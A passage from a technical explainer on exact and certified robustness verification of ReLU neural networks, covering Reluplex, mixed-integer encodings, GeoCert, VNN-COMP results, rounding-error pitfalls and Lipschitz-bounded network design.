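| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved on 1, violated on 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved on all | 7.8 |
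| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | proved on all | 3.5 |
| 5. Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timeout | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | violated | 11 |
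| 9. Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory. The violation of property 8 was a real discrepancy between the network and the lookup table. Simulations had also shown it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Property 7, the one that failed completely, covers intruders at any angle and heading and at any distance up to about 60,000 feet.

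For property 1, the solver made about 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, far fewer than the 2^300 on-off patterns of a single network. The deepest chain averaged 47 splits, so the solver never had to split most of the 300 ReLUs.

To test robustness, Katz and colleagues took one network and five arbitrary observations, and checked whether an ℓ∞ change of at most 0.1, 0.075, 0.05, 0.025 or 0.01 to each observation could alter the advisory. The radius was between 0.025 and 0.05 at two observations and at least 0.1 at the other three. At one of those three, the proof took 6 seconds for a change of 0.01, 221 seconds for 0.025 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for 0.1. Certifying a radius ten times as large took about 2,400 times as long, and still gave only a lower bound on the true radius.

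At another observation, Reluplex took 24 seconds to find a change of at most 0.05 that altered the advisory. It took 609 seconds to prove that no change of at most 0.025 did so. The proof took longer, even though it covered a smaller region, because it had to account for every observation in that region.

General-purpose solvers did much worse than Reluplex on these networks. Katz and colleagues tested five of them on eight easy problems, each of which had a violating input to find, with a limit of four hours per problem. Two solvers solved none, and two solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimizer, solved three within a second each and failed on the rest. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds each.

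### One binary variable per unstable ReLU

Gurobi did far better a few months later, with a different description of the network. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, turned verification into a mixed-integer program, which is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let a ReLU have input z between l and u, with l negative and u positive, and output y. Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that is 0 or 1 and require

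y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z, and y ≥ 0 then ensures that z is not negative. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and y ≥ z ensures that z is not positive. In each case, the remaining constraint has no effect. The four inequalities and the binary variable therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

A stable ReLU, whose input range doesn't straddle zero, needs no binary variable, because one linear equation describes it (y = 0 or y = z). Only the unstable ReLUs make the program harder than a linear program.

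The optimizer solves this program by branch and bound. It first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1. The last two constraints then cap y at u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle relaxation. Setting a to 0 or 1 is the same as switching the ReLU off or on.

This is why the ranges matter so much. Katz and colleagues had given Gurobi a similar encoding, but with one very large constant M in place of −l and u. Before any split, that encoding allows a ReLU with input 0 to output as much as M/2 instead of 0. With M = 1,000, that is 500, and the bound is useless until the solver has split nearly every ReLU. The encoding probably accounts for much of Gurobi's poor result on the aircraft networks.

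An experiment by Tjeng and colleagues supports this explanation. On a digit classifier, they replaced l and u with −M and M, where M was only the larger of |l| and |u|. The average time per image rose from 3.5 seconds to 77 minutes, nearly all of it spent on computing ranges, and the average number of cases in the search rose from about 2 to almost 1,300.

Their verifier first computes ranges using separate intervals, which takes almost no time. It solves linear programs for a tighter range only if the interval doesn't already show that a ReLU is stable. This roughly halved the time for computing ranges without weakening the encoding.

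The same program can compute the robust radius without bisection. Instead of fixing ε, one makes it a variable, requires every coordinate to change by at most ε, requires a rival's score to catch up, and asks for the smallest ε. On small digit networks that Weng and colleagues had used for Reluplex, this was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. (The Reluplex times came from the earlier paper, so part of the difference may be due to the computers.)

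### Exact accuracy of digit classifiers

Tjeng and colleagues mostly used the verifier with a fixed ε to find the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every allowed change. They call this share the adversarial accuracy, and the remainder is the robust error from the comparison of relaxations. In the table below, ε in the ℓ∞ norm is 0.1 for the digits and 8/255 for the colour photographs. A range in the "exact solver" column means that some images hit the 20-minute limit.

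| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable, on average | Robust error found by attack | Robust error, exact solver | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, convolutional | relaxed bound | 4,804 | 121 | 4.11% | 4.38% | 3.5 |
| Digits, convolutional | attacked images | 4,804 | 546 | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 136 |
| Digits, 2 layers of 200 | attacked images | 400 | 55 | 9.03% | 9.74% | 3.7 |
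| Digits, 1 layer of 500 | another convex relaxation | 500 | 298 | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 312 |
| Digits, larger convolutional | relaxed bound | 48,064 | 312 | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 46 |
| Photographs, residual | relaxed bound | 107,496 | 1,906 | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 15 |

The first network's exact adversarial accuracy is 95.62 percent, which means a robust error of 4.38 percent. According to Tjeng and colleagues, nobody had determined this number for a digit classifier before. The best earlier bounds put the robust error between 4.11 and 5.82 percent. Checking the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processor cores.

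The first two networks have the same architecture, but the second took almost 40 times as long per image. It has four to five times as many unstable ReLUs, and the solver could rule out fewer rival labels in advance. The slowest network had only 500 ReLUs, but 298 of them were unstable, and it took longer than a network with 48,064 ReLUs.

For the first network, the solver settled more than 95 percent of the images from the ranges alone, without branching. A few images took most of the work. For the network with two layers of 200 ReLUs, the solver needed no branching for at least half of the images, at most 2,129 cases for 99 percent of them, and 103,481 cases for the worst one, which is still far below 2^55.

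The record network, with more than 100,000 ReLUs, was easier to verify than its size suggests. It misclassifies 73 percent of the unaltered photographs, which count as errors without any search. Training had also made about 98 percent of its ReLUs stable for the allowed changes.

Computing the exact accuracy at ε = 0.1 also leaves most of the exact radii unknown, because for most images it shows only that the radius is at least 0.1. Verifying at larger ε may be much harder. In the first network, which its designers had trained for ε = 0.1, the number of unstable ReLUs rose sharply once ε passed 0.102. The training had made the network easy to verify only up to the intended radius.

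Simplifying a network after training can help the solver finish in time. Tjeng and colleagues set the smallest 80 percent of the 500-ReLU network's first-layer weights and the smallest 25 percent of its second-layer weights to zero. The network's ordinary error barely changed, from 4.18 to 4.22 percent, but the share of images on which the solver ran out of time fell from 16 to 3 percent. The proven upper limit on robust error fell from 30.81 to 18.26 percent, while the lower limit, which comes from the vulnerable images the solver found, rose from 14.36 to 15.03 percent. The gap between the two limits therefore shrank from about 16 percentage points to about 3.

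### Growing a ball through the linear regions

A solver can also search the input space region by region. *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019) introduced GeoCert, which grows a ball around the observation until it touches the decision boundary. The algorithm first computes the distance from the observation to each face of the linear region that contains it. It puts these faces in a queue and repeatedly takes out the nearest one. If that face belongs to the decision boundary, its distance is the exact radius. Otherwise, the algorithm steps across it into the next region and adds that region's faces to the queue.

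At the observation (0.1, 0), both ReLUs in the two-ReLU policy are on, and the region's two edges are 0.05 away. The decision boundary inside this region, x₁ = ½, is at distance 0.4. GeoCert first crosses the two edges and finds that the faces beyond them are at distance 0.1 or more. At 0.1 it enters the last region, where both ReLUs are off and A always wins. The smallest distance left in the queue is then 0.4, which is the radius. A method that checks only the first region would have stopped at 0.05.

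The smallest distance in GeoCert's queue is always a lower bound on the radius, because the ball has already passed through everything closer. Stopping GeoCert early therefore still gives a bound, while a yes-or-no solver that runs out of time on a query returns nothing for that query.

The search is correct because neighbouring linear regions share whole faces and don't overlap. Crossing a face normally switches one ReLU, so the algorithm can find the neighbouring region directly. Computing the distance to a face requires solving a linear program for the ℓ∞ norm or a quadratic program for ℓ2. A region can have as many faces as the network has ReLUs, which makes each step slow.

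Jordan and colleagues tested GeoCert on 128 images with two small networks that distinguish ones from sevens. The table shows averages for the ℓ∞ norm. Fast-Lip is a fast method by Weng and colleagues that bounds how quickly the scores can change near the observation.

| Network | Fast-Lip certificate | Exact radius | GeoCert time | Mixed-integer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ReLUs in 2 layers | 0.132 | 0.187 | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
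| 70 ReLUs in 3 layers | 0.136 | 0.191 | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |

GeoCert and mixed-integer programming found the same radii, and mixed-integer programming was faster. GeoCert did better on a network with 60 ReLUs in three layers, where neither method finished within five minutes. Starting from the Fast-Lip certificate, GeoCert raised it by 3 to 28 percent on five images in that time. Its bounds were also better than those from mixed-integer programming, but the comparison was not quite fair because the mixed-integer solver tested only radii of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 and could not return values in between.

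Sixty ReLUs were too many for GeoCert, although Tjeng and colleagues had checked networks with thousands. Their task was easier because they checked one fixed radius, for which training had made most ReLUs stable. GeoCert has to continue until it reaches the boundary, and it must visit every region that the ball touches on the way, unless a bound on how fast the scores change lets it skip some.

LayerCert, a later method introduced in *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020), reduces this work by using the network's layer structure. The first layer cuts the input space into large cells, and each later layer only subdivides them. LayerCert explores a large cell before its pieces, and if a fast relaxation shows that the decision boundary doesn't enter the cell, it discards all the pieces at once. Lim and colleagues prove that even the basic version,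 without this pruning, solves fewer and smaller programs than GeoCert. The upper bound on total running time is still the number of regions times the time to solve one program, and the number of regions can be exponential.

### A tree with 2^52 leaves

The experiments show large differences in solving time, but not how a search becomes unmanageably large. We can illustrate this with 100 independent copies of the two-ReLU policy, each with its own two inputs. A's score is 100 minus the sum of all 200 ReLUs, and B's score is always 0. If each input changes by at most r, the sum is at most 200r, so the radius at the origin is still exactly ½.

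We again test ε = 0.45 using the same branch and bound with the triangle relaxation. The root's bound is now 100 × (−0.35) = −35. The splits leading to a case must raise the bound by at least 35 to settle it.

In each copy, splitting one ReLU raises the bound by 0.45 if that ReLU is off and leaves it unchanged if it is on. Splitting both raises the bound by 1.35 if both are off and by 0.45 otherwise. Each split therefore raises the bound by at most 0.675 on average, so 51 splits raise it by at most 34.4, which is not enough to close a branch. Every leaf is therefore at depth 52 or more, and the tree has at least 2^52 leaves, about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. At a millisecond per leaf, the search would take more than 140,000 years.

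Most of the tree is even deeper. On the branch where every split takes the "on" case, the solver must split both ReLUs in 78 copies to gain 35, so that branch ends at depth 156.

Choosing better ReLUs to split would not help here, because the limit of 0.675 per split holds for any order. In other cases, a good order can greatly reduce the part of the tree that a solver has to explore, and *Learning to Split* (2025) trains a solver to choose one. The backward reasoning that let Reluplex settle one copy without splitting also fails at the root. B requires the 200 ReLU outputs to add up to 100, but any 199 of them could supply up to 179, so the solver can't infer anything about the last one.

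The size of the search tree also depends heavily on ε. For ε up to 1/3, the bound at the root is enough to decide the query, so the tree has one leaf. The same argument gives at least 16 leaves at ε = 0.34 and at least 2^34, or about 17 billion, at ε = 0.4. A bisection for the exact radius would have to test values even closer to ½.

Yet this network is easy to verify if the copies are solved separately. Each copy takes five bounds, as in the first table, for a total of 500. Each contributes at least 0.1 to A's score, so the score is at least 10 and A wins. This search needs 2^52 leaves only because it repeats the same short proof for every combination of cases in the other copies. Relaxing the two ReLUs of each copy together would avoid all the splits, since their joint output never exceeds 0.9.

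## Branch and bound at larger scale: what the verification competitions show

The network with 100 copies is an extreme example, and trained networks may rarely force such a large search. The best evidence on how often they do comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition, held since 2020, in which research groups run their verifiers on shared problems. The 2025 round had eight teams (one withdrew) and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 round had 13 verifiers and 30 benchmarks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

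### A fixed radius and a time limit

Each query in the competition consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs, a condition on the outputs and a time limit. In a robustness query, the allowed inputs usually form an ℓ∞ ball with a fixed radius ε around an image. Entrants don't have to compute the exact robust radius.

A benchmark is a group of related queries. Teams choose between cloud machines that cost the same, such as one with 64 processor cores or one with 32 cores and a graphics processor (GPU). A verifier gets ten points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets nothing if it runs out of time. The organizers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If two verifiers return different answers, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that demonstrates it.

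α,β-CROWN, developed by a group led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, won in both years. In 2025 it settled 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in the regular track, or 95 percent, and 606 of the 749 in the extended track, or 81 percent. The first figure is somewhat flattering. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half the teams vote for it, and 1,080 of the queries concern sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. All but one of the 124 queries that α,β-CROWN left open came from three benchmarks of image classifiers.

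### Attacks, multipliers and cuts

Several verifiers start with an attack, because a single counterexample settles a query. This often works. Of α,β-CROWN's 2,575 answers, 1,082 were counterexamples.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple verifier in the 2026 round, runs a gradient attack, then tries to prove the property with CROWN's fast linear bounds, and gives up if neither works. It never splits a case, yet it finished ninth of 13, ahead of some verifiers that do, partly because it entered every benchmark while some of its rivals entered only about half. Kaulen, who wrote it, wants to find out which benchmarks have become so easy that they no longer distinguish between good verifiers.

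α,β-CROWN continues with branch and bound when the fast bounds fail. It computes the bounds for many cases in parallel on a GPU, and it improves them by tuning two sets of numbers, α and β.

The α values are the slopes of the lower lines in the relaxation. For an unstable ReLU with input x, the line αx lies below the ReLU for any α between 0 and 1, so every choice gives a valid bound, but some bounds are much tighter than others. Suppose the margin is 0.1 − x + 2·ReLU(x) and x ranges from −1 to 1. This margin equals 0.1 + |x|, so its minimum is 0.1. Replacing the ReLU with αx gives the bound 0.1 − |2α − 1|. At α = 0 or α = 1, the two choices CROWN considers, the bound is −0.9, which is too low to show that the margin is positive. At α = ½ it is 0.1, which is exact. α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent.

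The β values account for splits. Suppose the verifier had split this ReLU instead of adjusting its slope. In the "off" case, x is at most 0, so the margin, 0.1 − x, is at least 0.1. But the fast bound minimizes over the whole range from −1 to 1 and gives −0.9 at x = 1, which is outside this case. A linear program would enforce x ≤ 0, but solving one for every case is slow.

β-CROWN adds a term βx to the margin, with β ≥ 0. Since x is never positive in this case, the term can only lower the margin there, so the minimum of 0.1 − x + βx over the whole range is still a valid lower bound. With β = 1 the bound is 0.1. With β = 0.95 it is 0.05, which also proves the case safe. The verifier can therefore stop the gradient ascent early without risking a false proof. Each split in a case has its own multiplier, and the GPU can optimize them for a large batch of cases together.

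Cutting planes tighten the relaxation by adding linear inequalities that every real observation satisfies but some points in the relaxation do not. One example is ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2ε, the inequality that made the joint relaxation of the two-ReLU policy exact. Adding it for each of the 100 copies settles their query without any splits.

Finding useful cuts is harder in a trained network because nobody knows in advance which neurons belong together. α,β-CROWN can derive cuts from the search. If it proves that a case with one ReLU on and another off is safe, no counterexample can have that combination, so a cut can exclude it from the rest of the tree. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University that came second in 2025, learns from failed cases in a similar way, using a technique from 3SAT solvers. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programming with the ranges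 it has tightened.

### Why parameter count is a poor guide

The table shows the share of queries that α,β-CROWN settled in selected 2025 benchmarks. Time limits marked ≈ are averages from the 2026 editions, calculated from the time budgets that Ladner and colleagues list.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Allowed inputs in a query | Time limit | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft turn advisories (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of encounters | 116 s | 100% |
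| Safety certificates for nine control tasks (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | the whole bounded state space | ≈90 s | 100% |
| Quadrotor stability (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | ring-shaped sets of states | ≈27 s | 100% |
| Aircraft taxiing controller (LinearizeNN) | 203,000 | 4 | regions of states | ≈15 min | 100% |
| Generated road images (cGAN) | 0.5–68 million | 5 | small ranges | ≈17 min | 100% |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | changes to one pixel, up to all | ≈20 min | 100% |
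| Logic formulas (SAT ReLU) | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | all values from 0 to 1 | ≈100 s | 100% |
| Photographs, 200 classes (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | small pixel changes | 100 s | 87.5% |
| Digits and photographs (CORA) | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | sets around an image | ≈30 s | 85% |
| Rewritten older problems (ReluSplitter) | 13,000–625,000 | 5–3,000 | as in the originals | varies | 77.7% |
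| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | small pixel changes | 100 s | 64.5% |
| Photographs, vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | pixel changes up to 1/255 | 100 s | 62.5% |

The vision transformers in the last row are the hardest in this table, although the largest network in the cGAN benchmark has about 900 times as many parameters. The cGAN networks have only five inputs, and the queries let them vary only within small ranges. VGG-16 has very many inputs, but some queries allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's neurons stable.

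Changing the set of allowed inputs can also make an image-based controller easier to check. The taxiing controller reads camera images, but its benchmark attaches a second network that generates the image from the aircraft's position, heading and two numbers describing the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs, and α,β-CROWN and five other verifiers settled all 60 queries. The resulting proof covers only images the generator can produce, so it gives no robust radius for arbitrary changes to the camera's pixels. The other control benchmarks also check properties over regions of states and don't measure the radius at an observation.

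ReluSplitter comes closest to a controlled experiment on what makes a query difficult. It rewrites a network so that the function stays the same but some stable neurons become unstable. For example, if a ReLU's input z always lies between 1 and 3, the ReLU outputs z. The sum 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. If the verifier relaxes them separately, it allows an output of 2.5 at z = 2. The exact radius does not change, but the verifier has more cases to check. α,β-CROWN settled 171 of the 220 queries, and the next best verifier settled 77. The set includes some of the original queries as well as the rewritten ones, so these numbers don't directly measure how much difficulty the rewriting added.

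The percentages in the table also depend on how the designers chose the queries. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that CROWN could verify without splitting, so the 64.5 percent applies to a harder set than the ordinary test images. For the vision transformers, they also removed nearly all images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. By contrast, most of α,β-CROWN's successes in the CORA benchmark were counterexamples. It found 131 among 180 queries and proved 22 of the remaining 49.

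### Rounding errors and wrong answers

The rounding errors that can invalidate a certificate depend on the order of the calculations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while doing the subtraction first gives 1. Different processors can add the terms of a long sum in different orders, so the same network may give slightly different scores for the same observation.

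Wu (2025), in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, told the competing teams that some counterexamples worked on one machine and failed on another. The organizers therefore published two sets of results. In one, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no error tolerance when they ran it, and in the other they allowed an error of 10⁻⁶.

This small change had large effects. Under the strict rule, NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, came first on CIFAR-100 by declaring 190 of the 200 queries safe. With the tolerance, 19 of those answers counted as wrong and its score on the benchmark fell to zero. Rounding may not be the main cause, because NNV also has a statistical method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. (The table above therefore uses α,β-CROWN's result, which had no wrong answers under either rule.)

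SoundnessBench, another 2025 benchmark, tests for false proofs by including a hidden counterexample in every query, so every "safe" answer is wrong. NeuralSAT gave 12 such answers and CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, gave 18. All 30 earned full points under the strict rule but counted as errors under the tolerant rule. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, but its own team had designed the benchmark. The designers consider a "safe" answer a likely sign of a bug in the verifier, which could be a programming error rather than a rounding error.

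For 2026, the organizers fixed the software that checks counterexamples and no longer allowed any tolerance on the inputs. If a counterexample violates the property only when an output error of up to 10⁻⁴ is allowed, the verifier that found it still gets full points, but the counterexample doesn't count against a rival that answered "safe". Two verifiers can therefore both earn full points for opposite answers to the same query. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on how the computer runs the network. The search for an exact radius leads to such cases because it closes in on the decision boundary, where the scores are nearly tied.

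Some verifiers account for rounding in their bounds. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, does so on CPUs, according to its developers, who don't make the same claim for its faster GPU mode.

A verifier can also output a proof for a separate, simpler program to check. For a "safe" answer, the proof reproduces the search tree and gives a short calculation for each leaf. For example, in the two-ReLU policy at ε = 0.45, when the first ReLU is off, B can catch up only if the second ReLU's output y is at least 1. But the relaxation gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.45, and neither coordinate can exceed 0.45 in absolute value, so y is at most 0.9. Together, these inequalities give 1 ≤ 0.9, a contradiction that the checker can confirm by arithmetic alone.

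Large search trees produce large proofs. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing intermediate results that the final proof doesn't need. Depending on the benchmark, the best method reduced proof size by 37 to 82 percent on average and checking time by 30 to 88 percent, while adding 7 to 20 percent to the verifier's running time. A checked proof protects against bugs in the search, but it applies to the network as a mathematical function, so the computed outputs can still differ slightly between machines.

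### How far solvers have pushed back the difficulty

The aircraft networks give some reason to doubt that NP-hardness matters in practice. In 2017, Reluplex took 50 hours to prove one of their ten properties and failed on another. In 2025, three verifiers settled all 186 queries about these networks with a limit of 116 seconds per query, which makes the 50-hour property at least 1,500 times faster to prove. Faster hardware accounts for part of the speedup, but one of the three verifiers, nnenum, ran without a GPU.

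The best verifiers could solve even networks built from logic formulas. The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes 100 random 3SAT formulas, half of them unsatisfiable, using the type of construction used in the first hardness proof. The formulas have up to 100 variables and 500 clauses. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all of them, while PyRAT and nnenum each proved only nine of the 50 unsatisfiable ones. Formulas of this size are also easy for modern 3SAT solvers, so the result doesn't contradict the hardness theorem.

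Progress may also become easier. Over two months, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write vibecheck, which came second in 2026. It combines most of the known techniques with a GPU search that Wehbe and Bak think may be new.

Training can make an even larger difference than a better solver. Interval training (or interval bound propagation) computes a range for every neuron during training. If a layer's inputs have midpoints c and half-widths r, its weighted sums have midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where W contains the weights, b the constants, and |W| the absolute values of the weights. Applying the ReLU to both ends of each range gives the next layer's input ranges. At the last layer, the training loss compares the lowest possible score of the correct label with the highest possible scores of its rivals. Gradient descent therefore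 favours weights that keep the ranges narrow, which makes more ReLUs stable.

ReLU-stability training aims to reduce the number of unstable neurons directly, by adding a penalty for every neuron whose range straddles zero. Tjeng and colleagues verified one digit classifier almost 40 times faster than another with the same architecture, partly because the faster one had fewer unstable neurons.

This is a strong argument against concluding from NP-hardness alone that exact verification is hopeless. A developer can choose a network that suits the verifier rather than having to verify an arbitrary one.

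### What the solvers still cannot do

Training for verifiability usually lowers accuracy. In Salman and colleagues' comparison, it roughly doubled the error rate on unchanged digits. The two vision transformers in the competition classify only about 60 percent of unchanged photographs correctly, on a dataset where good ordinary classifiers exceed 95 percent. That gap overstates the accuracy lost to training for verifiability, because the transformers are also small and one of them was trained mainly on attacked images, without any interval term.

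Such training doesn't guarantee easy verification either. The networks in the CIFAR-100 benchmark were trained using CROWN's bounds, but α,β-CROWN still left 71 of the 200 selected queries unsettled. The 2026 competition added a benchmark called "challenging certified training", with 60 queries on six networks and an average time limit of six minutes per query.

Even small networks can be hard to verify if they were trained without regard to verification. Salman and colleagues' normally trained digit classifier had only 200 ReLUs, yet their exact solver couldn't settle more than a quarter of the test images. Today's verifiers would probably do better, but the competition's successes on much larger ordinary networks come with restrictions. Some of the VGG-16 queries, for example, allow only one of the network's 150,528 inputs to change. The VGG-16 result therefore doesn't show that exact verification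 works for networks with 138 million parameters when every pixel can change by a meaningful amount.

Computing the robust radius for a policy takes several queries per observation, which multiplies the verification time. If a verifier could always answer within the 100-second limit of the photograph benchmarks, a bisection with ten queries would take up to 17 minutes for one observation. A policy that acts ten times per second has 0.1 seconds per decision, so computing the radius before each action would require verification to be about 10,000 times faster. A developer could instead compute radii for a sample of observations before deployment, but each result applies only to its own observation.

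Assuming that every query finishes is also optimistic, especially for the last few. If one times out, the result may be only a certificate instead of the exact radius.

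## Networks built with a Lipschitz bound: what they certify and what they give up

If the designers of a network know how fast its scores can change, they can compute a certificate each time it runs with a single division of the margin, without a search. The certificate may be far below the exact robust radius, and training a network to have large certificates reduces its accuracy.

### From the margin to a certificate

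Suppose the score vector g has Lipschitz constant L, with observations and scores both measured in the ℓp norm. A change of size r in the observation then changes the scores by a vector Δ of size at most Lr. If a is the chosen action and b a rival, a's lead over b shrinks by Δ_b − Δ_a. This is the inner product of Δ with the vector that has 1 in position b, −1 in position a and zeros elsewhere.

By Hölder's inequality, an inner product is at most the ℓp size of one vector times the ℓq size of the other, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The vector with entries 1 and −1 has ℓq size 2^(1/q), so the lead shrinks by at most 2^(1/q)·L·r. The action can't change while this is less than the margin, so

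R(π, s) ≥ margin / (2^(1/q) L).

For the ℓ2 norm, q is 2 and the certificate is margin/(√2 L). For the ℓ∞ norm, q is 1 and it is margin/(2L).

Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same small photograph. An ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. A network with a Lipschitz bound of L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

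### Why measuring the constant after training is hard

Computing L for a ReLU network after ordinary training runs into the same problem as computing the exact radius, because L depends on the linear region with the largest gradient and there can be exponentially many regions. The network is affine on each region, so it has a single gradient there. For a network with one output, L is the largest norm of these gradients (the ℓ1 norm if changes to the observation are measured in ℓ∞, and the ℓ2 norm if they are measured in ℓ2).

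*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (Virmaux and Scaman, 2018) proved that computing a network's Lipschitz constant L exactly is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) showed that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation within a factor of N^(1−c) for any constant c above 0, where N is the size of the network's description, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds.

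Froese and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant of networks with two hidden layers within any factor. Their proof uses the fact that it is hard to decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever has a positive output. They pass that output through one more ReLU. If the output is never positive, the resulting function is zero everywhere and its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise, the constant is positive. An approximation within any factor would distinguish these two cases and so solve the hard problem.

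They also found an exception for networks whose weights after the first layer are all nonnegative, though few trained networks have this form. Such a network computes a convex function, and its Lipschitz constant for the ℓ1 norm can be computed in polynomial time.

An upper bound on L is enough for a certificate, but computing a tight one takes a lot of computation. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) bound the constant near a single observation with semidefinite programs, which optimize over matrices that have no negative eigenvalues. These programs become intractable at a few hundred ReLUs, so Ebihara and colleagues first construct a smaller network that behaves identically near the observation.

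Estimating L from sampled pairs of observations takes little compute but is unsafe. The sample may miss the steepest pair, which makes the estimate of L too small and the certified radius too large. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, warn that such an estimate can silently break the guarantee on some inputs.

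The easiest safe bound is the product of the layers' own constants. A change of size r leaves the first layer with size at most L₁r, the second with at most L₂L₁r, and so on. The product is often much too large, as the two-ReLU policy shows. A's score is 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), B's is 0, and the exact ℓ∞ radius at (0, 0) is ½. On the four regions the gradient of A's lead is (0, 0), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) or (−2, 0), so its ℓ1 norm is never above 2. A's lead therefore has constant 2, and its margin of 1 certifies a radius of ½, which is exact. (No factor of 2^(1/q) is necessary when L already describes the difference between the two scores.)

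Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants certifies a smaller radius. In the ℓ∞ norm, a matrix's constant is its largest row sum of absolute values, which is 2 for both the first layer and the output layer. The product is 4, and the certified radius is ¼. Like the separate ranges, which also gave ¼, this bound assumes that a single change can move both ReLUs' inputs by 2r.

Such factors multiply with depth. If each of 20 layers contributes a factor that is 1.5 times too large, the product is more than 3,000 times too large. Overestimating the activation function's constant has the same effect. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan point out in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) that earlier work gave the sigmoid's constant as 1, although it is ¼. Over ten sigmoid layers, that difference makes the bound about a million times larger. Zhang and colleagues call the numerical bounds for standard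 pretrained networks vacuous.

### Layers that preserve length

In the ℓ2 norm, the product of the layer constants is exact for the two-ReLU policy. A matrix's ℓ2 constant is its largest singular value, the most by which it can stretch any vector. Both layers have a constant of √2, so the product is 2, which is also the length of the largest gradient. The bound is tight because the first layer stretches every vector by the same factor. Some change in the observation is therefore stretched by the full √2 in whichever direction the output layer is most sensitive to.

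Designers of Lipschitz-bounded networks try to make every layer preserve lengths. They use orthogonal matrices, which satisfy QᵀQ = I, so ‖Qx‖² = xᵀQᵀQx = ‖x‖². A stack of orthogonal layers has Lipschitz constant 1 at any depth.

Dividing an ordinary weight matrix by its largest singular value also gives it Lipschitz constant 1, but the layer then shrinks signals along directions with smaller singular values. If the singular values after division are 1 and 0.5, ten such layers can shrink a signal to about a thousandth of its size. The bound stays valid, but the margins and the certificates become tiny.

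An ordinary gradient step destroys orthogonality. One remedy is a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and I, but this only keeps the weights close to orthogonal, so the constant may exceed 1. A stricter method trains a free matrix θ and converts it into an orthogonal matrix whenever the network runs. The conversion starts from A = θ − θᵀ, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A. Two standard formulas then produce an orthogonal matrix:

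- the matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …;
- the Cayley transform, (I − A)⁻¹(I + A).

In the 2 by 2 case, *A* has one free number, *a*. The exponential is a rotation by *a* radians, and the Cayley transform is a rotation by 2 arctan(*a*). The layer remains a rotation whatever value gradient descent gives *a*.

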